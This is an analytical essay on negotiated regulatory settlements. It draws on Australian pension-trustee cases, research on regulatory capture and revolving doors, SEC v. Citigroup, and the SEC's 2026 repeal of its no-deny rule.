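A recent Australian scandal is the best test of the claim that settling returns money sooner, because some firms settled and others fought over nearly the same conduct. Thousands of Australians had moved their retirement savings into two investment funds, Shield and First Guardian, through large pension providers that act as trustees. Shield stopped withdrawals in February 2024, and both funds later collapsed. ASIC argued that the trustees should have watched the funds more closely.

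| Trustee | Fund | What happened | Money for investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macquarie | Shield | Admitted a breach and gave an undertaking in September 2025 | About A$321 million, paid that month |
| Netwealth | First Guardian | Admitted a breach and agreed to compensate investors in December 2025 | More than A$100 million, paid by January 2026 |
| Equity Trustees | Both | ASIC sued over Shield in August 2025 and later over First Guardian | None yet from these cases |
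| Diversa | First Guardian | ASIC sued in December 2025 | None yet from this case |

The cases against Equity Trustees and Diversa were still ongoing later in 2026, according to ASIC's *Federal Court declares Netwealth contravened the Corporations Act* (2026). So customers of the firms that settled got their money back at least several months earlier, and possibly years. The comparison is imperfect because the firms with the weakest defenses may have been the ones that settled. Macquarie also had reason to take the threat of a lawsuit seriously, since ASIC had sued Equity Trustees over the same fund only a month before.

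The two trustees that settled still had to go to court. In March 2026 a judge declared that Macquarie had broken the law, on facts it had admitted (ASIC's *Federal Court declares Macquarie contravened the Corporations Act* (2026)). Investors therefore got their money back along with a public court ruling, which the advice fee undertakings never produced. As a concession, ASIC didn't ask for a penalty. It called the circumstances exceptional and gave Macquarie's full repayment as one of its reasons (ASIC's *Macquarie admits to Shield contraventions and commits to pay affected members* (2025)).

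The claim that negotiation frees staff also has some support. Nearly 50 ASIC employees were working on the two funds in late 2025, with 12 court cases under way against 21 defendants. By contrast, ASIC reviewed what 21 banks were charging low-income customers, and the banks agreed to refund A$161 million without a lawsuit. A regulator couldn't sue 21 banks at once over account fees that average customers barely notice, so when small losses are spread over many people, those people would often get no refund unless the regulator negotiated one.

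But returning the money doesn't deter all misconduct equally well. Macquarie had failed to monitor a fund that lost the A$321 million, so repaying investors in full cost the company far more than it could have earned from their accounts. The firms that charged for advice they never gave had kept the fees. If such a firm has to refund customers only when a regulator catches it, it comes out ahead on average, even if it repays those customers in full.

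## How can capture be told apart from cooperation?

Washington Mutual's supervisors accepted its promises for four years, and ASIC let large financial firms settle without admitting they had broken the law. Both records look like capture, in which firms steer their regulator away from the public interest. But a cooperative regulator that follows the enforcement pyramid also starts with persuasion and gives second chances, so it can behave like a captured one for years. The two differ in their reasons for holding back, and scholars have argued since the 1950s about how to identify those reasons.

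### Four accounts of capture

Much of capture theory goes back to a letter that Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president in 1892. He advised against seeking the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would take the railroads' view more and more as it got older. The political scientist Marver Bernstein turned that prediction into a general theory in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). In his account, a popular campaign creates an agency, which regulates zealously while the public is watching. The public then loses interest, leaving the agency in contact only with the industry, and as the agency ages it comes to mainly protect the firms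 it once set out to control.

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually get regulation because they want it, often to keep out competitors, and that politicians supply it in return for votes and money. His examples included state limits on truck weights and licenses for various occupations. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their essay *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but the idea has been associated with him ever since.

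Stigler told researchers to infer a regulation's purpose from who benefits. The Harvard professors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think this method has produced many false diagnoses of capture. Every regulation benefits somebody, so a search for winners will always find some. Even Olney's letter shows only that one interested observer expected the commission to side with the railroads.

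In a chapter of the same book, the law professor James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators who spend their days with an industry can take on its assumptions and vocabulary, possibly without noticing, until they find it hard to imagine another approach. Because it doesn't require anyone to buy influence, cultural capture is plausible and very hard to prove.

Carpenter and Moss ask for three kinds of proof that a regulator has been captured. A researcher must state what the public interest required, in a form that others could disprove, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of that shift. Carpenter has since suggested in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that laws passed by Congress can stand in for the public interest. He and Moss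 also treat capture as a matter of degree, since a regulator can favour an industry and still leave the public better off than no regulator would. The type most relevant to settlements is what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get weaker enforcement instead of protection from competitors.

Almost no case fully meets this standard. Carpenter and Moss say the closest American example is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until Congress abolished it, but they doubt the proof even there. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, but think over-diagnosis is the more common mistake. Requiring intent makes sense for blaming an industry, but it matters less for designing safeguards, because a regulator that absorbs the industry's outlook by accident harms the public just as much.

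### What a low fine can't show

Suppose a regulator settles a case with a possible fine of $10 million for $3 million. In the earlier bargaining example, that amount would be scandalously low if the regulator had a 60 percent chance of winning, but ordinary if it had a 30 percent chance. An outsider who sees only the amount can't tell which was true.

A low fine doesn't prove capture, because the regulator may have accepted less money in exchange for repairs, as OSHA's area directors do, or may have had no penalty to threaten, like ASIC before 2019. A high fine doesn't prove independence either, because the firm may have paid it in return for a broad release from other claims. The amount is therefore useful only alongside other evidence, such as how strong the regulator's own staff thought the case was, how the regulator treated other firms for the same conduct, or what the firm did to influence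 the regulator.

### Why settlements are exposed

Settlement gives a firm more openings to influence a regulator than a trial would. The two sides talk in private, so no judge or journalist hears the arguments that the regulator accepts too easily, as one might in a public hearing.

The regulator also depends on the firm for information. A friendly relationship makes that information easier to get but can slide into deference, as Jake Bernstein, a reporter who covered the New York Fed, explained in NPR's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency*. According to an article in ProMarket, SEC lawyers deal constantly with the lawyers who defend companies but are unlikely to have any direct contact with the lawyers who represent investors, even when investors are suing the same company. The SEC's lawyers therefore hear the companies' view of investor lawsuits far more often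 than the investors' view.

Many officials later work for the industry. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites a study of 994 listed financial firms, 31 percent of which had a director or senior executive who had once worked for a regulator. The prospect of such a job can influence officials without the agreement that a bribe requires and a whistleblower can expose, since they only have to notice whom the firms tend to hire.

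All of this matters more when regulators have discretion over discounts. The FCA's fixed discount leaves less room for favors than OSHA's negotiated ones, but FCA staff still judge how serious the breach was, which determines the penalty before the discount.

### Inside the New York Fed

Bank supervisors' files are confidential, so outsiders rarely see how these pressures work. One exception is a report on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks. The New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, in 2009 why it had missed the financial crisis. ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings From Inside New York Fed* describes how Beim interviewed dozens of employees and blamed the institution's culture. He found that managers decided by consensus, examiners feared contradicting them, and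 layers of vetting weakened the examiners' findings. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the quotation, and he refused. His report stayed secret until a public inquiry into the crisis released it in 2011.

The New York Fed then hired expert examiners, as Beim had urged. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it placed inside Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before the New York Fed fired her, seven months after she started.

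Many of the recordings concern one deal. In January 2012 Goldman agreed to hold some of the Spanish bank Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary and return them a few years later, for a fee of about $40 million. This reduced the capital Santander needed and helped it announce early that it had met a European target. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get a "no objection" from the New York Fed. A Goldman executive told the examiners that the clause was there for the firm's own benefit, and they moved on. Afterward one of them worried that they were pushing Goldman too hard.

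By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the deal is weak evidence of capture. The New York Fed's general counsel had warned Silva not to assert powers the regulator didn't have, and Goldman itself had told the examiners about the deal, although only two days before it closed. Nothing in ProPublica's account shows Goldman setting out to soften its supervisors. Kwak's theory fits better, since the examiners seem to have worried about Goldman's goodwill without prompting.

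Another episode looks worse. Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked a policy on conflicts of interest, and her boss spent much of a 40-minute meeting trying to talk her out of it. She offered to submit the finding and let senior officials overrule her, but he didn't accept that. An open disagreement leaves a record that someone can check later, unlike a finding that never leaves the team. The New York Fed fired her the following week. It says it did so entirely because of her performance, and some colleagues had found her abrasive. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on whether she was right. Goldman called her concerns off base, but changed its conflicts policy after the recordings came out.

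### Two examiners, one bank

The New York Fed's story can't show how often supervisors are too soft. Measuring that requires two regulators who judge the same firm by the same rules. In 1994, Congress had state and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation as a natural experiment. Because the schedule determines who comes, a federal examiner is no more likely than a state one to arrive just as a bank gets into trouble. Any steady difference in their ratings must therefore come from the examiners.

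Each examination ends in a rating that runs from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure) and covers capital, loans, management and three other areas. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly undid this by upgrading more often. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where an examiner has the most room for judgment. The leniency also appears to have done harm. Agarwal and colleagues found that in states with bigger gaps, more banks failed and banks repaid less of the aid they received in the financial crisis.

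Even excellent evidence that a regulator is lenient can leave the reason unclear. Agarwal and colleagues' study of bank examiners is probably the cleanest measurement of regulatory leniency anywhere, but the researchers changed their minds about what caused it. In their 2012 draft, they wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of it. A year later they found no support for revolving doors as a cause. State examiners were more lenient when their agencies were short of money and skilled staff and when local unemployment was high, which had the largest effect. A supervisor who spares a bank so that it will keep lending to local employers is weighing a real public interest, perhaps badly.

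### The revolving door

In theory, if law firms hire SEC lawyers for their skill, a lawyer who hopes to join one should enforce the law aggressively to show that skill. If firms hire them for their contacts, the lawyer should go easy on potential employers. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31 percent had joined private law firms.

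The researchers measured how much money the SEC won, whether a criminal case ran alongside, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. They left out whether a case settled, because 93 percent of cases did and they couldn't tell whether settling showed laxity or toughness.

SEC lawyers who left for firms that often fight the agency had been tougher while they were there. Compared with lawyers whose future firms were in the middle of the sample for how often they fought the SEC, those whose firms were at the 75th percentile had cases with 28 percent more damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. The exceptions were lawyers based in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, and lawyers who joined firms with many SEC alumni. Both groups had weaker results on some of the measures, as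 one would expect if their future employers valued contacts.

Newer research points the other way. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao studied the employment records of 22 million federal employees (*Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, ProMarket, 2023). Federal limits on jobs after government apply only above a certain salary, which in 2026 is $197,200 for senior staff, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. The study found suspiciously many employees just below the threshold, apparently to avoid the limits. Regulators in that position pursued fewer enforcement actions and reduced the compliance costs of many rules.

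Both findings may be right. Future employers can see a trial lawyer's toughness in public court records, but an official who drafts a rule or decides whether to open a case has no similar record to show them. This fits Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2024), who suggest in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* that senior regulators use active enforcement to signal their competence. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) likewise argues that the effects depend on the agency and the private job, and that no single rule would suit all of them.

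Inspectors' attitudes are also a poor guide to how they enforce the rules. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied Australian nursing home inspectors and found three separate kinds of captured attitude: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with its difficulties, and lacking toughness. Former senior managers in the industry had less tough attitudes, and inspectors who hoped for an industry job were more likely to identify or sympathize with it. But neither attitudes nor careers explained much about how toughly inspectors enforced the rules. Tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave the agency, so an agency could grow softer even if no inspector's attitude changed.

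### How case selection misleads

The SEC study covers only the cases that the SEC took to court, a gap its researchers acknowledge. If a lawyer did a future employer a favor by dropping an investigation or handling the case in-house, it wouldn't appear in their data. Since 2010 the SEC has moved most of its settlements in-house, so the gap is larger now.

Suppose 100 firms with political connections and 100 without commit the same violations, each with a starting penalty of $1 million. In each group, the regulator has strong evidence against 50 firms and weak evidence against the other 50. It favors the connected firms by quietly dropping the weak cases against them and reducing their penalties more in the strong ones.

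| | Unconnected firms | Connected firms |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 50 settle at a 20 percent discount | 50 settle at a 30 percent discount |
| Weak evidence | 50 settle at a 60 percent discount | The regulator drops all 50 |
| Average discount in published settlements | 40 percent | 30 percent |
| Total paid | $60 million | $35 million |

Connected firms did better in both rows, but a researcher who compared the published settlements would conclude that the regulator was harder on them. Those settlements include the weak cases against unconnected firms, which raise that group's average discount, but not the weak cases against connected firms.

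Selection can also make a fair regulator appear to favor connected firms. Suppose a regulator halves the penalty for any firm that fixes the problem at once and takes 20 percent off for everyone else. Of 100 connected firms, 80 fix it at once because they are larger and have their own engineers, while only 30 of 100 unconnected firms do. The average discounts are then 44 percent for connected firms and 29 percent for unconnected ones, and the gap comes entirely from how quickly the firms made repairs.

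To avoid both errors, a researcher needs to know how strong each case was and which cases the regulator dropped. Regulators rarely publish either.

### Political money

Companies can also influence a regulator through politicians. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that firms and executives with long-term connections, built through lobbying and campaign contributions, were less likely to face SEC enforcement and paid lower penalties when they did. Contributions were most effective when they went to politicians well placed to press the SEC. Because Correia measured the chance of a case as well as its outcome, dropped cases distort the result less than in the invented example. Connected firms might still differ in other ways, such as having better lawyers.

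Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, studied an earlier stage, when SEC staff send companies written questions about their financial reports. Connected firms got more of these reviews, which covered more issues and involved more senior staff. The researchers consider this inconsistent with capture. But a review consists only of questions, so the SEC might question connected firms closely and still punish few of them. The early questions might also prevent violations it would otherwise have punished.

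Steel's *Lobbying Against Enforcement* provides the best evidence that firms try to influence cases. Its data on SEC investigations, obtained partly through a freedom of information request, fill some of the gap left by dropped cases. About half of the investigations involved firms that lobby, more than double the rate among firms in general. When an investigation began, politically active firms raised their lobbying spending by about 32 percent compared with similar firms that weren't under investigation. They also shifted their contributions towards incumbents and committee leaders, and their chief executives seem to have done the same. This is good evidence of the deliberate action that Carpenter and Moss ask for, but it doesn't show that the action changed how any case ended.

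### When politicians do the steering

Correia's results could also mean that the firms are victims, donating because they fear what happens to those that don't. A Techdirt writer raised this possibility in the headline *Is It A Shakedown When The Gov't Does It?* The invented example is ambiguous in the same way. If the weak cases should never have gone ahead, the regulator treated the connected firms properly and pressured the unconnected ones into paying $20 million.

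Settlements make it easy for politicians to extract concessions, because even a firm that is certain to win will pay something to avoid the cost of a trial. A firm can normally ignore a regulator that has no case, but a politician who wants a concession may not care what the lawsuit costs or whether it succeeds. If the government also controls something else the firm needs, such as approval for a merger, it can ask for much more.

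The settlement terms are probably the best clue. A captured regulator asks for less than its evidence justifies. A regulator that politicians are using tends to ask for things that have little to do with the alleged breach, such as a payment to a favored cause, and its timing follows politics instead of the investigation. Publishing the evidence with the terms helps outsiders spot either problem.

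Protecting an agency from politicians reduces the risk of a shakedown but can increase the risk of capture. Carpenter and Moss note that corrosive capture often accompanies an agency's growing independence from the legislature. An agency that no longer hears from politicians also resembles the one in Bernstein's theory, which hears only from the industry.

### What the remedies can do

Rotating staff is the simplest safeguard, and the New York Fed already tried to move its examiners every few years. But one of its supervisors noticed the problem within three weeks, so rotation at that pace is slow protection. Before 1994, state and federal examiners both reviewed the same banks in every cycle. Congress then had them alternate to save banks trouble, and the bank study found that supervision became more lenient. New examiners help only if they are at least as strict as the ones they replace.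 None of these researchers tested rotation of individual examiners within one agency.

Cooling-off periods have better evidence behind them, but they also have well-known gaps. When Robert Khuzami left his job as the SEC's head of enforcement for the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he couldn't appear before the SEC for its clients for a year, but he could advise his new colleagues behind the scenes, according to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*. Salary thresholds invite avoidance in Congress too. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that congressional staff kept their pay just below the level that would have barred them from lobbying their old offices for a year. The rules mostly cover direct ties for one or two years. A 2026 study of SEC filing reviews by Kubic, Silva and Toynbee suggests that professional loyalties last longer and extend beyond direct ties, according to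 McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* (2026).

Kalmenovitz and his colleagues estimate that tightening revolving-door rules would shrink the supply of federal staff by only 0.14 percent, according to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*. Removing the rules altogether would raise leniency by almost 3 percent. So the rules seem to have only small effects on staffing and leniency. The usual objection to stricter rules is that good people would refuse to work for the government, and the supply figure doesn't settle this because it counts people without measuring their ability. An agency could lose its best trial lawyers without losing many staff. Makkai and Braithwaite go further and call revolving-door bans a flawed policy. They see capture as a problem of particular situations, which a person's career history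 doesn't predict well.

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving a public-interest group, such as a union in a safety case, the same information as the regulator, a seat at the negotiations and the same right to sue. A firm would then have to win over the group as well as the agency. Johnson found that publicity about OSHA penalties worked much better where unions were strong, which indirectly supports the proposal, but nobody seems to have tested it on settlements. Carpenter and Moss point out that unions and activists can also bend regulation towards their own interests. Ayres and Braithwaite would guard against this by letting rival groups compete for the seat. Steel proposes a milder version, with outside participation in the oversight of enforcement and more disclosure of lobbying about open cases.

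Regulators can also have someone else approve the deal, as the FCA does. This makes sense because in the bank study leniency was greatest where examiners had the most discretion, but there is no direct evidence that approval panels produce tougher or fairer settlements. At the New York Fed, extra layers of review weakened findings. A panel is therefore more likely to help if it sees the investigators' original conclusions rather than a version their managers have softened. It should also review a sample of the cases the regulator dropped, because in the invented example the connected firms saved $20 million on cases that never became settlements and only $5 million on those that did.

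## Is a negotiated sanction legitimate?

Even a regulator that no firm has captured exercises power when it settles, and the people affected can ask whether it used that power properly. A trial publicly tests whether a penalty is lawful and fair. A settlement mostly replaces that test with the firm's consent, so its legitimacy depends heavily on how far that consent can justify the penalty.

### Consent under pressure

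Owen Fiss, a Yale law professor, wrote the classic attack on settling lawsuits, *Against Settlement* (1984). He compared settling to plea bargaining, in which a defendant gives up a trial under pressure. The poorer side in a lawsuit may lack the information to judge its odds, need money at once, or be unable to pay for a trial. The settlement then reflects that side's finances more than the merits of the case.

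In enforcement, this pressure is worst in small cases. Suppose the SEC seeks a $200,000 penalty from a self-employed financial adviser, who has an 80 percent chance of winning but would spend $500,000 on the trial. Fighting would cost the adviser $540,000 on average (0.2 × $200,000 + $500,000), so paying the whole penalty is much cheaper, even though the SEC would probably lose. In the earlier $10 million example, trial costs made up only $2 million of the $8 million the firm would pay to stay out of court.

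Large firms usually fear losing a case more than they fear the legal bills. *Regulation by Settlement* (Turk, 2017) traces their reluctance to go to trial to the case of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. A jury convicted it in 2002, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then little of the firm remained. After Andersen's collapse, firms avoided any trial that could destroy them, however strong their case, and prosecutors grew uneasy about ruining innocent employees and shareholders.

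Banning settlements wouldn't help the adviser, who would then have to find the $500,000 or give in anyway. Fiss wanted the public to stop treating a settlement as the equal of a judgment, but he didn't want to force anyone to litigate. The adviser would gain more from a cheaper hearing, because the right to a jury, which the Supreme Court strengthened in *Jarkesy*, is worth little to someone who can't afford to use it.

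### SEC v. Citigroup

Fiss also argued that courts exist to interpret the law and give it force, so two sides can settle without justice being done. Judge Jed Rakoff took a similar view in the best-known American case on the subject.

In October 2011 the SEC accused Citigroup's main US brokerage of misleading investors about a billion-dollar fund tied to the housing market. According to the SEC, Citigroup told them that an independent adviser had chosen the fund's assets, when the bank had helped to choose many that it expected to lose value and had then bet against them. Citigroup made about $160 million, while investors lost more than $700 million. On the day it sued, the SEC submitted a finished settlement to the court. Without admitting wrongdoing, Citigroup would give up the $160 million, pay $30 million in interest and a $95 million penalty, and follow new internal controls for three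 years.

Rakoff questioned both sides, held a hearing, and refused to approve the settlement. Rakoff (2011) wrote that two private parties can settle without agreeing on the facts, but here a public agency wanted orders backed by the court's power to punish contempt. No facts had been proven or admitted to show that the orders were justified, and he called judicial power used without such facts "an engine of oppression".

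He also thought the terms were poor. The SEC had charged Citigroup only with negligence, although its separate complaint against a Citigroup employee, Brian Stoker, alleged that the bank knew it would struggle to find investors if it told them the truth. Investors couldn't bring their own securities claims for negligence alone, and without an admission from Citigroup they would have to prove everything from scratch. The SEC hadn't committed to giving them the $285 million. Citigroup also promised not to break the same laws again, but the SEC conceded that it hadn't enforced such a promise against any financial institution for at least ten years.

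The SEC and Citigroup appealed. While the appeal was pending, a jury cleared Stoker in 2012. Because both cases involved the same fund, the verdict makes the SEC's wish to settle with his employer look more reasonable than it had the year before.

In 2014 the appeals court overturned Rakoff's ruling. "Trials are primarily about the truth. Consent decrees are primarily about pragmatism," the judges wrote, as quoted in SDNY Blog's *Second Circuit Reverses Judge Rakoff’s Rejection of No Admission SEC Settlement*. The court said a judge should ask whether a settlement is fair and reasonable, and whether any order in it would harm the public interest. That mostly means checking that the deal is lawful and clear, that it resolves the claims, and that the parties didn't collude. Rakoff had also asked whether the deal was adequate. The appeals court dropped that test, which it thought belonged to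 class actions, where a settlement binds people who took no part in it, whereas Citigroup's investors could still sue.

Rakoff approved the settlement that August. In his short opinion, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Citigroup Global Markets Inc* (Rakoff, 2014), he feared that such deals would now face "no meaningful oversight whatsoever". He asked how a judge could ever suspect collusion from a thin file that both sides had agreed on. The appeals court had answered that the SEC is "politically liable" if it fails the victims, and Rakoff replied that Congress had designed the agency to be free of political pressure. The appeals court had also reminded the SEC that it could bypass the courts entirely, and the agency soon did so with most of its settlements.

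Student editors of the Harvard Law Review argued in *SEC v. Citigroup Global Markets, Inc* that both courts had gone too far. They thought Rakoff shouldn't have demanded the truth, because establishing it is the purpose of a trial. But they also thought a judge who can't review the amount will end up rubber-stamping deals, because a penalty that is too small may be the only visible sign of collusion. They would have judges compare the payment with the firm's gains and the victims' losses, allowing for the agency's chance of losing at trial. Citigroup's $285 million was about 40 percent of what investors lost. By that measure it was fair if the SEC had a 40 percent chance of winning, and too low if its chance was 80 percent. The proposal is sensible, but it works only if the agency gives the judge an honest estimate of its chances, which it has little reason to do when it wants the deal approved.

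### What an admission costs

A firm that settles without admission pays the penalty but accepts neither the facts nor the blame. It wants this mainly because private lawsuits may follow. In the earlier bargaining example, a firm with a 60 percent chance of losing a $10 million fine and $4 million in private claims would pay up to $10.4 million to settle without an admission. If the regulator in that example insisted on an admission, settling would make the firm certain to owe the $4 million.

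- The most the firm will pay the regulator falls to 10.4 − 4 = **$6.4 million**. The regulator needs at least $5 million, so they can still settle. Victims get $4 million that might otherwise have gone to the treasury.
- If the private claims are worth $10 million, the firm would pay up to 0.6 × 20 + 2 = $14 million without an admission, but only **$4 million** with one. There is no deal.

In general, requiring an admission rules out a settlement once the private claims exceed (*C* + *R*) ÷ (1 − *p*), where *C* and *R* are the two sides' trial costs and *p* is the regulator's chance of winning. Here the limit is $3 million ÷ 0.4 = $7.5 million. With a 90 percent chance of winning, it would be $30 million. A regulator with strong evidence can therefore demand admissions and still settle, but it will lose many settlements if it demands them in every case.

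A regulator can also ask for a narrower admission. When Goldman Sachs settled a similar SEC case in 2010, it publicly acknowledged that its marketing materials had left out a hedge fund's role in choosing the assets, but it did not admit fraud.

### The rule against denial

For 54 years the SEC also barred settling defendants from denying its allegations. Under Rule 202.5(e), adopted in 1972, it settled only with defendants who admitted the allegations or agreed neither to admit nor to deny them. The SEC wanted to avoid the impression that it was punishing people for things that hadn't happened. Its standard contract barred any public statement that denied an allegation "directly or indirectly". Defendants also had to withdraw court papers in which they had already denied one (Peirce, 2024, *Unsettling Silence*). They could still contest the facts in testimony, or in lawsuits that didn't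 involve the SEC. If they broke the promise, the SEC could ask a court to reopen the case.

Critics called this a gag rule, and several defendants sued, arguing that it violated their free speech rights. They lost in the federal appeals courts for New York and Texas, though two of the Texas court's judges doubted that the rule was constitutional. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, rejected a challenge by a group that included Thomas Powell, whom the SEC had accused over oil and gas investments. It held that people can voluntarily give up constitutional rights in a settlement, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Reopening a case would only put both sides back where they started. The Ninth Circuit judges also warned that silencing defendants to protect public confidence in the SEC would be improper.

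The agency had defended the rule as recently as January 2024. Its secretary, Vanessa Countryman, wrote that the SEC gives up its chance to prove its case when it settles, so it needs a way to regain that chance if the defendant then denies everything (Axios' *SEC's so-called "gag rule" draws dissent from commissioner* (2024)). Commissioner Hester Peirce replied that the SEC got the better deal, because it avoided an expensive trial and also got the defendant's permanent silence, which no court would have awarded it.

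On May 18, 2026, the SEC repealed the rule and promised not to enforce the clauses people had already signed. It concluded that denials probably do little harm, and that the rule could make the agency look as if it were shielding itself from criticism (SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026)). It added that social media had blurred the line between public and private statements, that most federal agencies have no such rule, and that some defendants might now settle who wouldn't before. On June 8, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission repealed its own 1998 version for much the same reasons, effective immediately so that nobody would delay a settlement to wait for the change (Federal Register's *Rescission of Policy Relating to the Acceptance of Settlements* (2026)). Three weeks later, the Supreme Court declined to hear Powell's case.

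Both agencies also relied on knowing of no case they had reopened over a denial. This is weak evidence that the rule did nothing, because there would also be no such cases if the threat of reopening had deterred denials. Clark Neily of the libertarian Cato Institute, which had campaigned against the rule, reports that many former defendants are now eager to tell their stories (Neily (2026), in *Once Silenced by the SEC, Now Free to Speak*), which would mean the clause had kept them quiet.

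Supporters of the repeal see it as a victory for free speech. Ben Schiffrin of Better Markets, a group that wants tougher financial regulation, objected that the SEC hadn't asked for public comment. He also said the agency should want there to be no doubt that its sanctions rest on real violations (Miami Herald's *US SEC rescinds policy on denials of wrongdoing in enforcement actions*).

Lawyers who defend firms are less sure that their clients have benefited. The SEC's staff may now refuse to soften the wording of an order, since a firm that dislikes it can say so publicly, and investors often base lawsuits on that wording. The SEC may also demand admissions more often, according to National Law Review's *SEC Rescinds “No-Deny” Settlement Policy* (2026). Jonathan Richman, a defense lawyer writing in Bloomberg Government's *SEC ‘Gag Rule’ Cancelation Removes a Settlement Bargaining Chip*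 (2026), thinks bargaining may change little, because an agency that saw no value in firms' promise not to deny its allegations won't demand concessions for giving it up. This seems plausible for the current commissioners, but a later commission could value the promise more and bring the rule back.

### What the public learns

Rakoff believed that business people often see a modest penalty without an admission as the price of staying on good terms with a regulator rather than a sign of guilt. Fifteen years later the commodities regulator made almost the same observation to defend the repeal of its policy on denials, arguing that denials do little harm because the public typically understands that firms settle for practical reasons. If that is right, the public learns little from such a settlement, with or without a denial. Neither Rakoff nor the agency cited a survey or an experiment.

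The nearest evidence is Johnson's study of OSHA press releases, which suggests that an unproven accusation can deter. The releases improved compliance at nearby workplaces even though no judge had ruled and the employer had usually conceded nothing. But any factory manager can see what is wrong with an unguarded machine, whereas financial firms often disagree about whether the conduct was illegal, and an accusation that nobody has proved or admitted doesn't settle that.

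### People outside the negotiation

Citigroup's investors had lost more than anyone, and they had no part in the talks. The appeals court answered that they could still sue. That helps a pension fund with millions at stake, but not customers who lost $50 each or a competitor that lost business because it obeyed the law. Fiss raised the related problem that the person who signs for a group may have no real authority from its members. A regulator that settles on behalf of investors has the same problem, because it hasn't asked them.

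Some settlement procedures already give outsiders a chance to be heard. Under the Tunney Act, a 1974 law on antitrust settlements, the US Justice Department must publish a proposed settlement, explain its likely effect on competition, and accept comments for 60 days. A judge then considers whether the remedy is adequate, which the Citigroup ruling barred judges from doing in SEC cases. The Harvard editors cite scholars who believe the act still deters overly lenient deals. The European Commission must similarly publish a summary of a firm's proposed commitments and give outsiders at least a month to respond.

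A firm will pay less for a deal that outsiders can undo, as with unions in OSHA cases. But a right to comment doesn't let outsiders undo a deal, because the regulator can read the comments, explain why it disagrees, and go ahead.

### Different terms for similar firms

Rakoff compared Citigroup's terms with Goldman's. Goldman had made $15 million from its deal and paid a $535 million penalty, about 36 times its profit. Citigroup had made $160 million and agreed to a $95 million penalty, about 60 percent of its profit. Rakoff thought Citigroup's alleged conduct was, if anything, worse.

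The SEC explained the difference by saying it had charged Goldman with deliberate misconduct, which allows a larger penalty. Rakoff called this circular, because the SEC never explained why Goldman's conduct was more deliberate. Unequal terms are often fair, since the evidence is stronger against some firms than others and some put things right faster. There may have been a good reason here, such as a damaging email in only one case, but the SEC gave no reason that anyone could check.

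Fixed penalty scales make this easier to judge. Because the FCA's discount for early settlement is fixed, any difference between two firms that take it must come from how the FCA rated their breaches. But scales reward only the conduct their designers thought of, and agencies can abandon them. In May 2026 the commodities regulator's enforcement staff dropped a tiered matrix they had introduced only the year before for firms that report their own breaches and cooperate (Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Division of Enforcement Issues New Cooperation Policy* (2026)). A steep fixed discount can also add to the pressure to settle. The adviser who would probably win at trial has even less reason to fight if the offer is 30 percent lower.

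### Rules made by settlement

An American agency that wants a new rule must normally publish a draft, take public comments and respond to them. Many agencies must also justify the costs to a White House office, and a court can strike the rule down if the reasoning is poor. Turk argues that financial regulators avoid these checks through what he calls regulation by settlement. An agency adopts a new reading of the law, then settles in quick succession with every large bank in the same line of business, often for billions of dollars. His examples include the manipulation of benchmark interest rates, the sale of mortgage-backed securities and foreign bribery. Once the banks have all signed, the whole industry treats the agency's reading as the law, although no court has considered it.

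Agencies have always had informal ways to make policy, such as guidance documents, but courts tend to defer less to an agency that used a less formal procedure, and an agency that wants to stretch the law usually needs a more formal one. In a settlement, an agency can stretch the law with hardly any procedure and little risk of court review, because a bank that has agreed to the terms won't appeal.

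In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Rise of Financial Regulation by Settlement*, Turk argues that banks change their products quickly and look for gaps between rules, so an agency that can act only through formal rules will always be behind. Regulation by settlement leaves firms unsure what the law is, and several agencies may punish them for the same thing without coordinating, but Turk doesn't conclude that regulators should stop using it.

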